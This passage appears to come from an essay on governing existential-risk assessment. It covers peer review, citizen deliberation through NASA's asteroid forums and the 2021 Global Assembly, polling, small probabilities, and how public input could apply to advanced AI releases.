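The signatories disagreed about peer review, the most familiar filter. Futerman says David Thorstad has defended it publicly, while Erica Thompson has criticised it. Halstead would trust a report with paid expert reviewers over the median peer-reviewed study, because journal reviewers rarely check the mathematics and may favour senior authors. But he thinks the median peer-reviewed study is better than a typical forum post, and that research on AI would gain from more peer review. Futerman doubts that anyone can be an expert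 on an event that has never happened, though he thinks review could help establish sound methods and stop well-known authors from getting most of the attention. Halstead prefers to pay reviewers and publish their reports, which would suit pluralists too, because readers could see where the reviewers disagreed with the author.

Specialists should check the work in their own discipline. An archaeologist can judge whether a colleague has dated the end of a city correctly, but people from other disciplines should help to judge whether that city's fate is evidence about a global collapse. All assessors should define the event and period they are assessing, separate evidence from opinion, and explain what would change their minds. Where parts of an estimate can be checked, organisers can give more weight to people who have been accurate before.

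Researchers should also test a questionnaire before relying on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* first defined a catastrophic financial loss as at least $10 billion. A pilot showed that this was too low, because estimates of the damage AI was already causing exceeded it, so the study raised the threshold to $100 billion. But it left the upper limit of the category below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fitted neither category, a small mistake that a reader who had never studied AI could have spotted.

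## What happens when the public takes part?

Cremer and Kemp think citizens should help decide which risks humanity takes, not only find mistakes in questionnaires. They propose sending plans for reducing existential risk to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens for approval. Two exercises give some idea of how this could work. In 2014 nearly 200 Americans advised NASA on asteroids, and in 2021 a hundred people from around the world spent 11 weeks discussing climate change.

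### The argument for democracy

Cremer and Kemp use Landemore's definition of democracy, in which a large and varied group of people with equal power discuss a question and then combine their preferences, for example by majority vote. This kind of democracy is a matter of degree, so surveying citizens or recruiting a more varied group of researchers would also be a step towards it.

One of their three reasons for democratising the field is that everyone shares the projects of avoiding extinction and shaping the future, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. This is their best reason, because it would hold even if the public were no wiser than the experts. It supports giving people a say in what to do about asteroids, but not in estimating how often asteroids hit the Earth.

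They also argue that inclusive groups make better judgments, relying on Hong and Page's theorem and Landemore's use of it. This argument is much weaker for probabilities of extinction, because nobody can tell which of two estimates is closer to the truth.

Cremer and Kemp's last reason is that voters restrain extreme measures. Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep, and they could use the fear of extinction to justify almost anything. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. (The powers may not have caused the deaths, because a government that is already losing control may also use more emergency powers.) Cremer and Kemp doubt that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the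 chance of a utopia. They add that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

Most of this evidence concerns elected governments, which are very different from assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. Elected governments also have a mixed record on nuclear war, the most relevant hazard. As Cremer and Kemp themselves point out, the United States responded to that threat by giving one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons.

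### What citizens could contribute

Citizens could contribute facts, a different framing of the problem, a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and consent to measures against it. The dispute over influenza research shows why these contributions should be considered separately. A cleaner at a virus laboratory might know that staff often ignore a safety rule, which would change the risk estimate. Neighbours might ask why the choice is between banning the experiments and allowing them, when the laboratory could move somewhere remote. Even if everyone agreed on the risk, somebody would still have to decide whether the research was worth it. And a plan to quarantine the neighbourhood after an accident would probably fail if residents refused to cooperate.

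In 1996 the US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* proposed combining these contributions with those of experts through an "analytic-deliberative" process. The process alternates between analysis, which uses systematic methods such as measurement and modelling to answer factual questions, and deliberation, in which experts, officials and affected citizens discuss which questions need answers and what the answers mean. In the influenza case, residents might ask what would happen if an infected worker took the bus home, and analysts would estimate the consequences. If the estimate was alarming, the group might propose that workers isolate after an accident, and the analysts would estimate how much that would help.

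The National Academies argue that every attempt to inform a decision starts from some view of the problem, and that people who see the problem very differently will find the result inadequate. They cite an earlier review of the clean-up of nuclear weapons sites, which called for involving the public from the planning stage, before anyone had fixed the scope of the risk assessment. But they had little proof that the process worked. In many of their examples, nobody had carefully evaluated it, and there was no clear definition of success. They also acknowledged legitimate concerns about whether the process was practical.

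### Asteroids in Phoenix and Boston

NASA organised its forums with ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy researchers. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015), in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, report that 98 people attended the Phoenix forum and 88 attended the Boston forum a week later. The organisers advertised widely, received 466 applications, and tried to choose groups that resembled each state's population. They gave low priority to space enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew. Each participant received $100.

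Careful selection could not fully correct for the imbalance among applicants. About 14.6% of Arizona's population had not finished high school, compared with only 1% of the Phoenix applicants, or about three people.

Participants read background material in advance and began the day with a 40-minute planetarium show. They then sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator, watched a short video before each session, and could ask NASA's experts questions. In the first 90-minute session, on finding asteroids, about 88% of participants preferred a space telescope to the existing system or a larger network on the ground. The telescope would cost several hundred million dollars, but Tomblin and colleagues could not tell how much the cost had influenced the vote. The vote is weak evidence of how much risk people would accept, since nobody had to say what NASA should give up to pay for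 the telescope.

The second session was about stopping an asteroid that was already on its way. Participants could choose more than one response. The table gives the percentage who chose each of four responses in seven of the ten scenarios.

| Damage, time until impact and chance of impact | Nuclear explosion | Ramming it with a spacecraft | Civil defence | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional, 4 years, 75% | 56.8 | 66.8 | 75.5 | 3.8 |
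| Regional, 4 years, 25% | 41.0 | 62.0 | 72.3 | 6.0 |
| Continental, 20 years, 50% | 73.3 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 2.2 |
| Continental, 20 years, 10% | 41.1 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 21.1 |
| Global, 20 years, 50% | 74.5 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 6.4 |
| Global, 20 years, 10% | 70.2 | 47.8 | 40.4 | 6.4 |
| Global, 50–100 years, 10% | 39.4 | 42.6 | 24.5 | 14.9 |

Support for a nuclear explosion was 32 percentage points lower at a 10% chance of impact than at 50% when the threat was continental, but the difference was only about 4 points when the threat was global. Participants seem to have thought a global disaster called for drastic action even at 10%, which is close to the attitude of people who study existential risk.

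The order in which people heard the probabilities could also explain the result. One group considered the continental threat, first at a 50% chance and then at 10%. A different group considered the global threat, first at 10% and then at 50%. People who have already chosen a nuclear explosion at 10% have no reason to drop it at 50%. The organisers could have separated the two explanations by varying the order within each group.

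The votes also complicate Cremer and Kemp's view that citizens restrain extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that the public has little support for using nuclear weapons, but a nuclear explosion was the most popular response across the ten scenarios, with an average of 62.3%. Exploding a bomb in space is different from dropping one on a city. Some participants refused to choose it under any circumstances, but many who were reluctant at first accepted it when the threat became large enough. If people accept drastic measures when a threat is frightening enough, whoever describes the threat has a lot of influence over what they accept.

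Tomblin and colleagues found 28 kinds of concern in participants' written explanations, 18 of which were not in the briefing. People asked what would happen if a rocket carrying a nuclear device failed at launch, and whether a solid asteroid would call for a different response than a pile of rubble. Only one researcher sorted the answers, so the exact count is unreliable. NASA's engineers had probably already thought of most of these problems, so the list is more useful as evidence of what people would want explained before they consented to a plan.

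### How the day shaped the answers

The organisers called the largest asteroids "planet-killers", although the ones in the scenario were only one to five kilometres across, compared with about ten for the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. One at the smaller end of the range would be a worldwide disaster but would probably leave survivors. The participants were therefore voting on something between a global catastrophe and extinction, under a name that suggested total destruction.

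David Gamez, a participant in Phoenix, recalls in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the planetarium played music from *Armageddon*, a film in which astronauts save the Earth by blowing up an asteroid with a nuclear bomb. He says the rest of his table wanted to use a nuclear bomb too. He worried about fallout at first, but changed his mind when the others asked whether it mattered compared with hundreds of millions of deaths. Their argument was reasonable, and nobody can say how much the music affected the votes, but it was an odd choice for a day meant to find out what people thought of nuclear explosions in space.

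Participants were meant to influence others at their table, and they did. In the four-year scenarios, all 11 votes for using conventional weapons came from a single table. If opinions within a table of seven have a correlation of 0.3, the 98 people in Phoenix are statistically equivalent to only about 35 independent voters. This may help explain a large difference between the cities on a later question, which asked whether to bring a whole small asteroid or a boulder from a large one into orbit around the Moon. The boulder option won 90.7% of the vote in Boston but 62.4% in Phoenix, although both groups had used the same briefing material.

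NASA also influenced what people discussed. It helped write the questions and reviewed the briefings, and its staff wanted to ask how to capture an asteroid instead of why to do it. The asteroid mission was controversial at the time, and when ECAST's social scientists drafted some broad questions about it, NASA's programme leaders found them provocative.

Torres and Fowler interviewed NASA staff in 2019 and found that the agency's communications and legislative offices were afraid of upsetting plans that Congress and the White House had already approved. One employee described the worry that the public might want something "180 degrees different". The same employee said the agreement with ECAST let NASA's organisers control the exercise, and that the agency's leaders would not have trusted one run by ECAST alone.

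So if the organisers hadn't restricted the questions, there might have been no forum at all. But the restriction turned out to matter, because the asteroid programme ended in 2017 and the mission never flew. The participants had chosen how to carry it out, but the organisers had deliberately left out the more important question of whether NASA should attempt it.

### What NASA did with the result

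The forums had a better chance of affecting a decision than most public consultations, because NASA had to choose between the whole asteroid and the boulder, and ECAST brought the forums forward so the results would arrive in time. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* argues that taxpayers also had a stake in the wider programme, since NASA's spending on near-Earth objects had doubled from about $20 million in 2012 to $40 million in 2014.

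NASA chose the boulder option, which 76% of participants had preferred. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, says in the Issues in Science and Technology account that public support was not the deciding factor but may have pushed the choice "over the threshold". Jason Kessler, who ran NASA's side of the project, says the forum results were not among the formal criteria, although the agency's leaders asked for a summary.

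This is decent evidence of a small effect, but it comes from people who supported the project and were looking back eight years later. Memories of the forums aren't always accurate. One participant recalls that every table wanted NASA, not a private company, to protect the Earth, but in the votes on a global threat, only 17.9% chose NASA working alone, while 69% chose an international consortium that included NASA and 29.7% chose private industry.

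Johnson had also expected the public to prefer the boulder, because it seemed the logical choice, so NASA could easily follow the public's preference. A public vote for the other option would have been a better test of the public's influence, and nobody knows what NASA would have done in that case. NASA has not held another such forum. Mahmud Farooque, ECAST's coordinator, says other federal science agencies have supported much larger exercises but have not used them to make decisions about their programmes.

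### A hundred people for the whole world

No government agency was in charge of the 2021 Global Assembly. Its organisers wanted citizens to have power independent of institutions (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). They also chose participants more randomly than NASA and ECAST had. They picked 100 points on the globe by lottery, using a NASA map of population density, and then recruited community organisations near each point (Global Assembly, *The Core Assembly*). A second lottery chose the members. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reports that 60% of members came from Asia and 17% from Africa, half were women, and 70% earned $10 a day or less. Almost no group in existential risk studies has a similar membership.

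The members spent 68 hours together online between 7 October and 18 December, whereas the two NASA sessions on defending the planet had lasted three hours. A team of more than 50 people supported the discussions. Of the 100 members, 98 stayed to the end, while about half of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament dropped out.

Good support costs money. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, lists the project's funding as nearly $1 million, or about $10,000 per member, though the project also included local assemblies and cultural activities. ECAST had told NASA that its pilot would cost less than $200,000.

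A group of 100 people cannot represent every view, even if a perfect lottery selects them. If 1% of humanity, or some 80 million people, holds an opinion, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that no one in the group holds it.

The members considered how humanity could address "the climate and ecological crisis" in a fair and effective way. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* explains that the Knowledge and Wisdom Committee chose this question and produced the information booklet. By the organisers' design, 32% of the members did not think climate change was a crisis, the same share as in the world's population. Those members could argue about what was fair or effective, but the question already assumed that there was a crisis. The funders included the European Climate Foundation, which was unlikely to be neutral on that point either.

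The committee could reply that its job was to keep the discussion grounded in evidence, and the evidence for dangerous warming is very strong. An assembly that spent its first month on whether the problem existed would have had less time for solutions. This seems a good reply for climate change, but it would not work for a hazard on which experts disagree.

The assembly's declaration called on governments to uphold the Paris Climate Agreement. Members read it out at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow on 1 November, according to Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action*. The best opportunity to reach governments therefore came only 25 days into the 72-day assembly.

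Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the project in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. According to the evaluation's summary, one of the project's aims was to set a precedent for bringing ordinary citizens into international negotiations. But no government had to respond to the declaration. The assembly's independence protected it from the kind of control that NASA had over its forums, but it also meant that the members' conclusions were not tied to any particular decision. A sponsor could offer both independence and a link to a decision if it let an independent group set the question and prepare the briefings, and promised in advance to explain publicly any recommendation it rejected.

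### Why not just hold a poll?

An opinion poll is cheaper and reaches more people. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public thought a serious AI accident by 2050 was less likely than the experts did, and the results could not show why. People may have known less about AI, trusted governments more, or picked a number that felt moderate.

Wording can matter even more in questions about extinction, as the institute found when it asked the public for odds instead of percentages. It would be hard to say whether the odds or the percentages better reflected what people thought. In a deliberation, a facilitator could show people both answers and ask them to explain the difference.

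Tomblin and colleagues wanted to learn what people think, and why, after they have heard the main facts and discussed them with others. They insist that their forums were neither a survey nor a poll. But participants become less typical as they learn. After 68 hours, a member of the Global Assembly knew far more about climate change than her neighbours did, and she may have come to want things that they would reject. This is a good reason for Cremer and Kemp's second step, in which a wider group has to approve what an assembly recommends.

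### Can people handle small probabilities?

Some participants in the NASA forums struggled with probability. When the chance of impact fell from 75% to 25%, one wrote that this made the strategy "even more certain because lower probability". Tomblin and colleagues also count as a misunderstanding one participant's argument that no response was sure to work, so combining three would improve the chances. That argument is sound as long as the responses don't interfere with one another. If each has a 60% chance of working and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 93.6%.

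But the forums did not test small probabilities, because the lowest chance of impact in any scenario was 10%. For an asteroid about three kilometres across, the chance of an impact in a given 20-year period is about 1 in 500,000. A 10% chance is 50,000 times as high, and is the kind people would face if astronomers had already found a dangerous asteroid. Most decisions about extinction risk come earlier, when the probability is much lower.

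Experts have trouble with probabilities too, as the inconsistent answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. Training and better explanations might therefore help more than excluding the public would.

One way to explain a small probability is to convert it into average deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-a-million annual risk of extinction equals an average of 8,000 deaths a year, and a 1-in-10,000 risk equals 800,000. These numbers are much easier to compare with deaths from malaria or road accidents, but they leave out everyone who might have been born later, which to a longtermist is most of the loss. An organiser who uses only this conversion therefore takes a side in one of the field's main disputes, perhaps without noticing. It would be fairer to show people the average deaths and then ask how much weight they give to future generations.

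### What this means for advanced AI

Since 2024, organisers have also asked the public about AI, through national citizens' panels and the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. Extinction is a harder subject to put to the public than asteroids or climate change, because there is no agreed body of evidence to include in the briefing. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a much higher estimate than the superforecasters, and presenting only one figure, or an average, could settle much of the discussion before it began. Participants should see both estimates, hear from someone who believes each, and learn how the forecasters arrived at them. They could then consider what they would want companies to do if either group were right.

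Companies also release models too quickly for citizens to realistically deliberate on each one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after warning that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. An assembly as long as the one on climate change would still have been in session. But citizens could help set standing rules in advance, such as what evidence a company must have before it releases a model at that level and who outside the company must agree. They would not need to know how to attack a browser to say how much remaining risk is too much, which OpenAI's leaders did not say.
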